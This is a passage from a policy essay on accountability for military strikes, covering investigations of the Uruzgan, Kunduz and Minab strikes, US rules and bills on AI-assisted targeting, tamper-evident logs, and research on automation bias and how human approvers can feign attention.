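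Their frankness also helped the investigators. If the gunship's crew had been choosing their words for an investigator, the camera operator might have kept his uncertainty to himself, and the investigators would have lost some of their best evidence. A force that makes people more conscious of the recorder could get tidier but less honest recordings.

The Kunduz crew asked what softening meant, which rules applied, whether to hit the building or the people, and which building it was. These questions were mostly about permission. Nobody asked how the commander knew who was inside or whether he could see the place, and the investigators criticised the crew for not asking. This resembles what Holder describes at Uruzgan. But the investigators found that the Kunduz strike broke the rules of engagement, since nobody had seen a hostile act. A crew that applied those rules properly would not have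 fired, so too much attention to compliance was hardly the problem.

When a crew gets all the right answers, that can also satisfy a reviewer. Less than two hours after the gunship stopped firing, the special operations air command received an alert about possible civilian casualties. An officer there reviewed the recording with a military lawyer and judged the strike "procedurally correct". The crew had confirmed the target and obtained the commander's intent and authorisation. An email to a general mentioned ten minutes of discussion about the target before the attack and raised only one possible problem, the choice of rules cited.

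The later investigators used the same recording and concluded almost the opposite. They came from outside Afghanistan and had several weeks, more than 65 witnesses and the knowledge that the building was a hospital. But the decisive step, comparing the words on the tape with the position of the convoy, was fairly simple. The first officer seems instead to have checked that the crew had said the right things.

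### The name on the approval

The approver at Kunduz was plainly at fault. He ordered an attack he had no authority to order, on a compound he couldn't see, to protect a convoy that nobody was attacking. The investigators held that even a strike on the compound he meant to hit would have been unlawful. But the gunship crew, with help from his controller, made the error that killed the patients. He had asked for an attack on the intelligence compound, and they picked out the wrong building. His initials were good evidence that he had approved a strike, but not that he and the crew had the same building in mind. If the controller had read out the gunship's coordinates along with the initials, somebody might have noticed that they were for a different building.

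The captain's responsibility at Uruzgan is harder to judge. Other people gave him a false picture, and he waited for hours before acting on it. But the convoy was driving away when he ordered the attack, and the Los Angeles Times put it seven miles from him. McHale found that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He could have found out more or held fire, so the bad reporting only partly excuses him.

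Both investigations placed blame beyond the approver, though critics of named sign-off might have predicted that it would stop there. After the Uruzgan strike, McChrystal reprimanded brigade and battalion leaders. The *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) acknowledged problems among ground forces, operations centres and the Air Force's own drone crew. The 16 people disciplined over Kunduz included a general. The recordings helped investigators look beyond the approver because they covered many other people involved.

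General John Campbell, who had ordered the Kunduz investigation, rejected several of its broader findings because they concerned matters "unrelated to the proximate cause" of the strike. He kept the sentences that faulted several headquarters for poor planning and risk management. Most of what he rejected is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge whether he was removing irrelevant material or protecting someone.

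### What changed afterwards

The recordings did lead to some corrections. After Uruzgan, McChrystal ordered standard terms for people to use under stress and new training exercises, some based on real cases. Within about three weeks of the Kunduz strike, the headquarters in Kabul had added the no-strike list to the process for approving operations. Until then, a plan could be approved without anyone consulting the list.

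However, some of the faults recurred. McHale's investigation had called for standard terminology in 2010. Five years later at Kunduz, a controller asked a gunship to "soften the target" and deliver a "PAX cocktail" (PAX means people), and investigators listed this improvised language among the causes of the strike. Command posts failed to help the commander at Uruzgan and again at Kunduz, and Said found communication breakdowns at Kabul in 2021. This suggests that lessons recorded in a report can fail to reach later crews, but it doesn't prove that the training failed, because the units were different each time and years had passed.

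In Kabul, the military's early reviews got the facts wrong, and the public correction came after reporting by journalists who had no access to the drone's recordings. At Kunduz, the hospital's staff knew at once what had happened and told everyone they could reach. The families of the people in the Uruzgan convoy, who came from poor villages in the neighbouring province of Daikundi, had fewer ways to make themselves heard. When a force misreads a recording, the error may go uncorrected unless someone outside the force already has reason to doubt the official account.

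### The strikes that nobody investigated

Three known failures cannot show how many errors the recordings prevented. If a crew dropped a doubtful target because someone might later listen to the tape, nobody died, so no general opened an investigation and no newspaper asked for the transcript. Such cases may be common or almost non-existent. To estimate their number, researchers would need the files on strikes that crews considered and abandoned, and some way to tell whether the prospect of review influenced those decisions.

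The Kunduz investigators came closest to looking beyond the disaster itself. In the days before the hospital strike, American aircraft had carried out 22 other strikes around the city in support of ground troops. The ground force had authorised 13 of these itself, as self-defence. The investigators reviewed the earlier strikes and cited them as one of the clearest signs that commanders did not understand the rules. Nobody had noticed this confusion earlier, apparently because none of those strikes had caused a scandal. An outside reviewer who checked a few of the 13 might have found it before the gunship took off, although it is unclear who would have had time to do so during four days of nearly continuous fighting.

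## What military rules require to be recorded

Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened at Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul because aircraft and command posts had recorded it. When software helps to choose a target, investigators also need to know what the software recommended and why. Since 2020 several governments have promised that their military AI will be traceable or auditable, but most of the policies are about how engineers built and tested the software rather than how to trace a strike to the person who approved it.

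Suppose software had picked out the truck with the launcher for Colonel Averill. A rule might require the system to be auditable, so that an engineer could later identify the version that was running and its training data. It might require someone to be responsible for the software or its use. Or it might require a record of the engagement, showing what the software recommended and who approved the strike at 14:32. A force can meet the first two requirements without keeping a record of the engagement. The treaty duties to investigate imply such a record, but an AI policy could require one explicitly.

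### What governments mean by traceable

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that AI should be traceable. Personnel must understand the technology and how developers made it, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Most of that material exists before anyone fires a weapon. Another principle makes personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but does not specify which of them is responsible for a particular strike.

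Most of the other texts follow a similar pattern.

| Text | Operative words | What the words apply to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ethical principles (2020) | "transparent and auditable methodologies" | How developers built the system |
| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The design of the weapon |
| Political Declaration (2023) | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Development methods and documents |
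| NATO principles (2021) | "clear human responsibility" | Developing and using AI |
| JSP 936 (Britain, 2024) | "Responsible AI Senior Officers" | Senior people in defence organisations |
| Defence AI policy (Australia, 2025) | "Accountable Officers" | Responsible people |
| Guiding principles from the UN talks (2019) | "responsible chain of human command and control" | The command that operates the weapon |

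None of these passages requires a force to record who approved a particular strike. A force may well keep that record under its ordinary targeting procedures, as American strike cells do, but it could stop without breaking any of the promises in the table.

The Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not legally binding. Under it, defence personnel should be able to audit the system, but it does not offer the same access to a court or to the parents of children killed. NATO's separate traceability principle is mainly about reviewing and validating AI applications.

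Britain and Australia come closer to naming people. JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rulebook for dependable AI, makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations use it. This could matter a good deal if the software proves unfit for use. But an officer who is responsible for adopting a targeting program may never hear about the truck, and Averill may never have met that officer.

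In UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states agreed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They went on to negotiate more detailed text, and a Review Conference of the treaty is due in November 2026. The 2019 principles rule out a weapon that operates outside any human chain of command, but an army could satisfy them without recording which member of the chain approved each attack.

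### Signatures for the weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require manual control. A person might assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself.

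This limits what a named sign-off could record. If a commander releases a weapon over a valley at noon and it selects a truck as its target at 12:40, the file can show who released the weapon and when, but not who approved the target, because nobody did.

The signatures the directive requires are for weapon systems. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

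Congress has gradually required more reporting on this process. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for 2026 also requires it to give the committees written notice of each waiver, with the reason and expected duration. The public learns less, and DefenseScoop (2024) described officials as tight-lipped about which weapons had gone through review and what the reviews had found.

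Acquisition rules are still being written. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. The 2026 act requires guidelines for evaluating future models and a standard framework for assessing those already in use, covering development documents, testing and security. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so the assessment could exclude a specialised tool used in a few strike cells.

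Testing also creates records. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would require testers to try each system against realistic, adaptive enemies and repeat the tests after changes. Before a system is fielded, officials would have to verify that the screens, training and procedures let commanders exercise judgment. Each verification would be valid for three years, and someone would have to monitor whether new conditions or data were making the system unreliable.

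An auditor with all these files could probably find out whether testers had ever shown the software a launcher parked beside a house. The files wouldn't show whether Averill looked at the age of the imagery, because a test can show only that an officer is able to exercise judgment with a system, not whether an officer did so on a particular occasion.

The Coons-Reed bill would put much of the 2020 principles into law, but the clause that matches the traceability principle includes only the wording about understanding the technology and omits the wording about transparent and auditable methods. The testing might also lack money, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for it by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

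### The order to rewrite the directive

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues note that it treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that.

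The memorandum's paragraph on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and makes commanders answerable for respecting the limits in these areas. The memorandum does not require anyone to record strikes. It does call for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. That would be difficult without some kind of log, though the log need not identify anyone.

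The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the rewrite. The 2023 version therefore remains the safer guide to what the directive requires.

People also disagree about what a new version should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. A drone that chooses its own target plainly qualifies, but a program that only puts the truck on Averill's screen is a harder case, even though it may do more than the drone to determine who dies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

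The House Armed Services Committee took a similar view in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the draft would extend the Pentagon's guidelines to AI that supports planning, target development, the choice of munition or recommendations to attack. This could matter more to a strike cell than any change in the wording about human judgment, because a rule on records doesn't help investigators if it doesn't cover the software the cell used.

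### An accountable commander for each engagement

The American proposal closest to a named sign-off is Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which he introduced on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend, prioritise or attack targets. The Secretary of Defense would have to ensure that a "designated commander" is identified as accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much the AI contributed.

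The HALO Act would also require each system to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, including the designated commander's identity, in enough detail for a later review. It would therefore impose all three duties. For the truck strike, a reviewer could see why the software had flagged the vehicle, what the crew did next and who was accountable. Another clause would require the system to show operators the quality of its data in real or near-real time, which might have alerted Averill to the fourteen-month-old image before the approval.

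The weak point is the definition of the designated commander. This is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain with "operational or administrative command authority" over the system. Read literally, that could be a general several levels above Averill who never saw the request, or even one who looks after the unit's training and equipment. The log would probably still show what Averill did, but somebody else would be accountable under the law. Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top applies here.

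The bill also requires the designated commander to exercise ultimate judgment and control over the use of force. No general could do that for each of several hundred strikes in a day. The phrase "class of engagements" could avoid this problem, since one designation might cover every launcher in a province for a month. But the commander's name would then be attached to a policy on launchers, and the decision about the two figures at the north door need not have anyone's name on it.

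The clause on records requires only enough detail to make a review possible. It does not require anyone to read the records, so officers might still have little reason to expect questions.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has almost the same clause on records, but it designates no accountable commander and requires the records only "to the maximum extent practicable". It would add a central file of failures and near misses, including cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Investigators could then learn from errors that a crew caught in time.

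The Senate Armed Services Committee based its draft of the 2027 defence bill largely on the Coons-Reed text and added substantial parts of Kelly's. According to Liang's summary, the draft would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. This would fill a gap in the older policies by covering what the system does in use as well as how engineers made it. However, a log could fully record why the software chose a truck without naming Averill.

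The House committee's draft is clearer about which people must be identified, though it is vaguer about the machine. Basumallik and colleagues quote it as requiring procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House bill from July, uses the same three verbs. Under that wording, the people identified would include the officer who approved the truck strike, which seems closer to the truth than the HALO Act's choice of the highest-ranking officer. The drafters should still require the force to keep the name with the record of the strike, since it could otherwise comply by identifying the officer in a duty roster that it later throws away.

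Together, the House and Senate clauses would come close to providing the record investigators need. The Senate clause would preserve the software's reasons for selecting the truck, and the House clause would identify Averill and whoever could have called the strike off.

One argument for putting any such duty into law is that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, makes this point in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), but he warns that a law without mechanisms for accountability may preserve only "the appearance of human control".

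### What survived in the defence bill

The Senate committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to move towards debating the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes normally needed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a later text, dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The headings in its procurement and research titles include autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, but no general rule on strike records or identifying commanders. Such a rule could easily be in a later title, on general policy or cyberspace, so these headings don't show whether either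 committee's clause survived.

### Whether the duties slow commanders

The White House memorandum states that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" on military AI. A commander could object more specifically that records and checks for each engagement take too long. A target such as a launcher may leave while staff fill in fields, and an enemy whose software fires without a signature may hit first. The problem grows with the number of weapons, because one officer cannot approve every target for a large group of drones attacking at once. The Pentagon is preparing for more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new deadlines for a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

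Some people who favour oversight share part of this worry. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting and planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also thinks that needless constraints could lead to missed opportunities, and that it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A law that requires particular checks could stay in force after the weaknesses that justified them have been fixed.

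Supporters can reply that recording a decision takes much less time than checking it. Software can save its recommendation, the age of its data and who clicked "approve", all without delaying anyone. If the force already requires a commander's approval, keeping the name with the log adds almost no time. The objection about speed is therefore weak against the Senate committee's clause and most of the HALO Act's clause on records.

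It is stronger against a requirement in Beyer's bill. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a source that does not come exclusively from AI. Defences against incoming missiles would be exempt. If each check took one person ten minutes, a campaign that hit 1,000 targets in a day would need about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. An army that plans its strikes two days ahead could manage that. But for the truck, the check would add ten minutes to the eleven that Averill took, nearly doubling the time, unless someone ran it while the lawyer and the weaponeer were working.

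Supporters of such checks think some delay is worthwhile. At a September hearing, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, while an AI system may weigh the same factors in a way nobody can follow. If software replaces those specialists, an army gains speed partly because they are no longer there to object. A second source would restore a little of that scrutiny.

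Neither side has measured how long these duties take. Beyer's bill would require the Pentagon to report, within a year, how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That would be useful, but it would count a strike that missed its launcher together with one that a second source had rightly stopped. Kelly's file of near misses could help separate the two. Congress would also need to know what was actually at the target in a sample of the strikes that the checks stopped or delayed.

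## What a log can show when software proposes the targets

Even if Congress passed both committees' clauses on records, and the log showed the software's reasons beside Colonel Averill's name, an investigator could still wonder whether Averill had decided anything. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September hearing raised a similar doubt, warning that human approval may not guarantee control.

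An approval is evidence of judgment only if the person who gave it would have refused a bad target. If Colonel Averill approves 100 targets in a row, the log looks the same whether Averill studied each one or clicked through them all.

### Making a log hard to alter

Before asking what an entry means, an investigator has to trust that nobody has changed it since the strike.

User authentication ties each entry to an account. If officers log in with an identity card and a PIN, the log can show that somebody had a particular officer's card and knew the PIN. But if the strike cell leaves one console logged in all night, every entry from it will carry the name of whoever logged in first.

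Time stamps need a shared clock, because the chat, the video and the targeting software may run on different machines. If the chat server's clock ran six minutes fast, the analyst's 14:27 message about two possible children would be stamped 14:33, and Averill would seem to have approved the strike before anyone raised a doubt.

Engineers protect the entries themselves with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed linking records by including the hash of one in the next. The hash of entry *n* is then *h(n)* = *H*(*h(n−1)*, entry *n*), where *H* is the hash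 function. Part of Averill's log might look like this, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

| Time | Entry | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:27 | Analyst: two small figures at north door | 7c1e | a94d |
| 14:32 | Col. Averill approves | a94d | 03bf |
| 14:36 | Crew releases weapon | 03bf | e652 |

If someone later changes "two small figures" to "no movement", the first entry's hash will no longer match the copy, a94d, in the line below. A forger who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from that entry on, so the force also has to store the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach. Surety, a company that used Haber and Stornetta's method, printed its hashes in small notices in The New York Times.

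An armed force could do something similar without giving away secrets. A hash reveals almost nothing about the file behind it, as long as each entry includes random characters to prevent guessing. The force could deposit a hash of its log file with a judge every night. If a court opened the file ten years later, a lawyer for the dead children's parents could check that it hadn't changed since the deposit. The force could still lose the file or refuse to open it, and a hash can't recover doubts that nobody recorded.

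When software proposes the target, the log also has to record what the program displayed at the time. Developers update programs and analysts correct databases, so a month later the same request might produce a different recommendation.

### Seconds per approval

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting program built by Palantir that included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. The campaign hit targets at the same rate, one every 86 seconds, but the time an officer has for each target also depends on how many officers share the work.

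| Targets a day | One approver on duty at all times | Ten approvers, eight hours each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 4 min 48 s | 16 min |
| 1,000 | 1 min 26 s | 4 min 48 s |
| 3,000 | 29 s | 1 min 36 s |

The first row uses the output that a European general described to The Economist, and the last row uses the output the general hoped for. The times assume that approvers take no breaks and are never interrupted. They also don't account for approvals given in advance, so a high rate of strikes is a reason to check the logged time of each approval but can't replace that evidence.

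The best-known report of very short reviews comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target, mainly to check that he was a man, before authorising a bombing. One described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

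At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also told Abraham that the army had checked a sample by hand and found the program was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, it would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. Some of the mistakes reportedly involved men who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and checking that the target is male would not catch these.

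The Israeli army denied this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and said that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders can't tell from the two statements who is right. A log would be good evidence, though, because 20-second reviews would leave thousands of closely spaced approvals by the same few accounts.

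### Whether people check the machine when they must answer for it

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes it failed to announce a problem that the instruments showed, and sometimes it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, and the researchers varied what they would have to justify.

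Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for narrower things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. This is the most useful finding here for designing a sign-off, because an officer in a busy campaign may well be held accountable mainly for speed, and a named approval would then show which officers were slow.

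The results for professional pilots were less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots in a simulator and told some that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

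Some of those pilots followed a false alert and later remembered warning signs that would have confirmed it, though those signs had never appeared. An officer who writes "confirmed on video" after accepting a recommendation could likewise be sincere but wrong, so an investigator should compare the written reason with the log of what was on the screen.

A second signature may add less than it seems to. In a related experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation failed to flag and to follow its bad advice.

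Newer experiments have used AI advice, one of them in a setting much like a strike cell. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images and asked whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. Participants decided, heard a robot's opinion and decided again. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. No lives were at stake, but the researchers had asked participants to take the task seriously and had shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians.

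The researchers could see the damage because they had recorded each person's judgment before the robot gave its own. A log of only the final answers would have shown the people and the robot mostly in agreement, and a reviewer might have taken that as a sign that both were right.

Making people decide before they see the software's advice can also help them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI adviser for choosing healthier ingredients. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when they were just shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so officers might press for a quicker interface.

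### Signals of attention, and how to fake them

A force could log more than the click on "approve", but, as with checklists, a reviewer will probably learn less from each extra signal once officers' careers depend on it.

| Signal | What it suggests | How someone could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent on the file | There was time to read it | Leave it open and do something else |
| Images and pages opened | The approver looked in the right places | Click through everything |
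| Refusals of the software's advice | The approver is willing to disagree | Refuse a few targets at random |
| Written reason | The approver thought about this target | Paste an old reason or have a language model write one |
| Judgment entered before the advice appears | The approver had an independent view | Enter "uncertain" every time |
| Planted false targets | The approver catches errors | Learn what the plants look like |

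Refusals are especially easy to misread. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer who refuses ten at random will on average remove one of the wrong ones, leaving nine wrong among 90, so the approved list is still 10% wrong. Another reviewer studies the files and also refuses ten, but eight of those are wrong, which leaves two wrong among 90, or about 2%. Both reviewers have the same override rate, so someone has to find out what was at the refused sites to tell them apart.

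Variation in viewing time may matter more than the average, because a careful officer should spend longer on a doubtful file than on an easy one. If the software forces everybody to wait 60 seconds and Colonel Averill approves every target after 61, the colonel is probably just waiting for the time to run out.

An officer's response to planted false targets is the hardest signal to fake without reviewing the targets. Airport screening systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a live targeting queue, however, an officer could approve a planted target and someone later in the process could send it to an aircraft. A force could avoid that danger by planting false targets only in exercises, but it would then learn only how officers behave when they know nobody will die.

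### How a school stayed on the target list

The strike on Minab on 28 February 2026 is a real case against which to test these points, although much of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources.

Nobody had tried to hide that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was no longer part of the Revolutionary Guard's naval base next door. Besides the fence, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and the school's years-long online presence. Satellite pictures from December 2025 show dozens of children in the yard, according to Harici's summary of CNN's reporting, *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*.

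The Pentagon's official target data comes mainly from a database built in the 1980s that relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval building seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database. Analysts looked at the site several more times without correcting the entry. Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the site "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

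As the war approached, analysts were trying to update thousands of targets. According to Harici, they prioritized moving targets and immediate threats to American forces. Fixed sites could wait, including the one at Minab, whose record was by then more than ten years old. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN report carried by KSL, says that Central Command created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information.

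The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed appeared in both the old database and its replacement. Three unnamed sources told CNN about the bypass, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. A senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

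Staff had fewer specialists to help them. ProPublica reports that Central Command's ten-person team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk to one person, although the command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

On the first morning of the war, the school told parents to collect their children. Most had half an hour or less before at least two missiles hit the building. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room. Airwars (2026), which traces civilian deaths, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported higher figures for both.

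### The report nobody has published

One source told CNN that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened" (quoted in Common Dreams). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The investigating officer had reportedly submitted a report in April. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), twenty-five senators demanded the full text by 20 July. In his own letter eleven days later, Kaine asked how analysts formally report a concern about a target, what happens to the concern, and who else had to sign off on the report.

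Cohen reported that an unnamed American official gave CNN a less suspicious reason for the delay, saying that the failures went back years and involved many layers, so they needed further examination. President Trump doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report.

In September, Bloomberg reported the internal review's findings. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, lists old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in artificial intelligence. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the review would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays this, adds that the review had been nearly finished for months.

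Some of this story is much better established than the rest.

| Claim | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| The site had visibly become a school | Satellite pictures that outsiders have examined |
| At least 157 people died | Names that Airwars collected |
| The target data still labelled it military | Unnamed officials, through several news organisations |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Unnamed sources, through the Los Angeles Times |
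| Senior commanders bypassed warnings | Three unnamed sources, through CNN |
| Too much trust in AI contributed | Bloomberg's account of an unpublished review |

The middle claims are consistent with each other, and the senators took them seriously enough to demand answers. Several outlets repeated CNN's report, but that doesn't make it better supported, because they all depend on the same three people.

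### What AI had to do with it

In March the unnamed sources mostly cleared the software of blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that a fixed site like the base would have come from a list people had compiled over decades. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. AI might even have caught the mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school. According to Gizmodo, officials also told The New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause.

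Bloomberg's September account seems to contradict them, but both could be right. The software may have had no part in labelling the building and still have made people less careful about the label. Just Security warned of something like this in the spring, when it wrote that a targeting program fed with old database codes could give those codes "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer looking at a ranked list of targets on a modern screen might assume that the program had checked each one against recent pictures. If so, automation bias would have led the officer to trust a check that neither a person nor the software had made.

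A good log could settle much of this by showing whether Maven ranked the site, which database the label came from, what date the screen displayed and whether anybody opened a recent image. The public doesn't know whether such a log exists. The published accounts also don't define "too much trust", which might refer to one officer's habits or to a decision years earlier to spend money on the new software instead of the old database.

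Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more AI. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that compares every target with public maps and sends anything odd to a person. That would probably have worked at Minab, but it would also create more warnings for commanders to bypass.

### If every bypass had carried a name

A senior officer had to approve adding the school to the list, so an ordinary named sign-off probably existed and didn't save anyone. The question is whether a separate record for each bypassed warning would have saved lives.

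If half the entries on the list had carried warnings about old data, a warning on the Minab entry would hardly have stood out. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of automatic drug safety alerts and found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of them. If 1,000 targets had carried a warning and an officer needed two minutes to type a reason for bypassing each one, the typing would have taken about 33 hours. Most officers would soon have started pasting the same reason, such as "time-critical, accept risk", into every box.

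Getting fresh information would have taken much longer than typing reasons, but it may still have been feasible. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a target with a recent picture, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or just over three days for 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts. For 3,000 targets it would take more than nine days. In their letter, the senators complain that the administration had weeks to plan. The half-hour figure is a guess, and the analysts were busy with targets that could return fire. Still, a commander who had to sign off on skipping the check might have asked how long it would take, and might have been told a few days.

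The record would work better if fewer cases required a name and a reason. Software could let routine warnings through with a simple log entry and require both only for a fixed site in a town, when the latest picture of the site is more than, say, five years old. The base at Minab should have met that description. A commander can think about 40 such cases, and a reviewer can read them.

It also matters who would have read the list of bypasses. CNN reported that commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. A superior who wanted targets quickly might have taken a long list as a sign of good work if no one else saw it. The students in Skitka's experiment checked the automation more when they were accountable for accuracy. A reviewer outside Central Command who read the list before the first day of the war could have asked for accuracy.

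After the strike, the benefits would have been more certain. Investigators would have known within hours who bypassed the warning, when, and what reason they gave. This record might also have made a prosecution possible, because a charge of dereliction of duty would, according to Just Security, depend on tying the failure to a particular person. Commanders would have known a prosecution was possible when they typed their reasons.

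Naming the person responsible for the bypass might also have made the story too simple, because it would have identified one commander and none of the people who left the analyst's tool unconnected, postponed the new database or revalidated the site. The site's entry had been wrong for about a decade, and the unnamed official who spoke of many layers had a point. The person blamed in a moral crumple zone is usually a junior operator, but can also be a senior officer.

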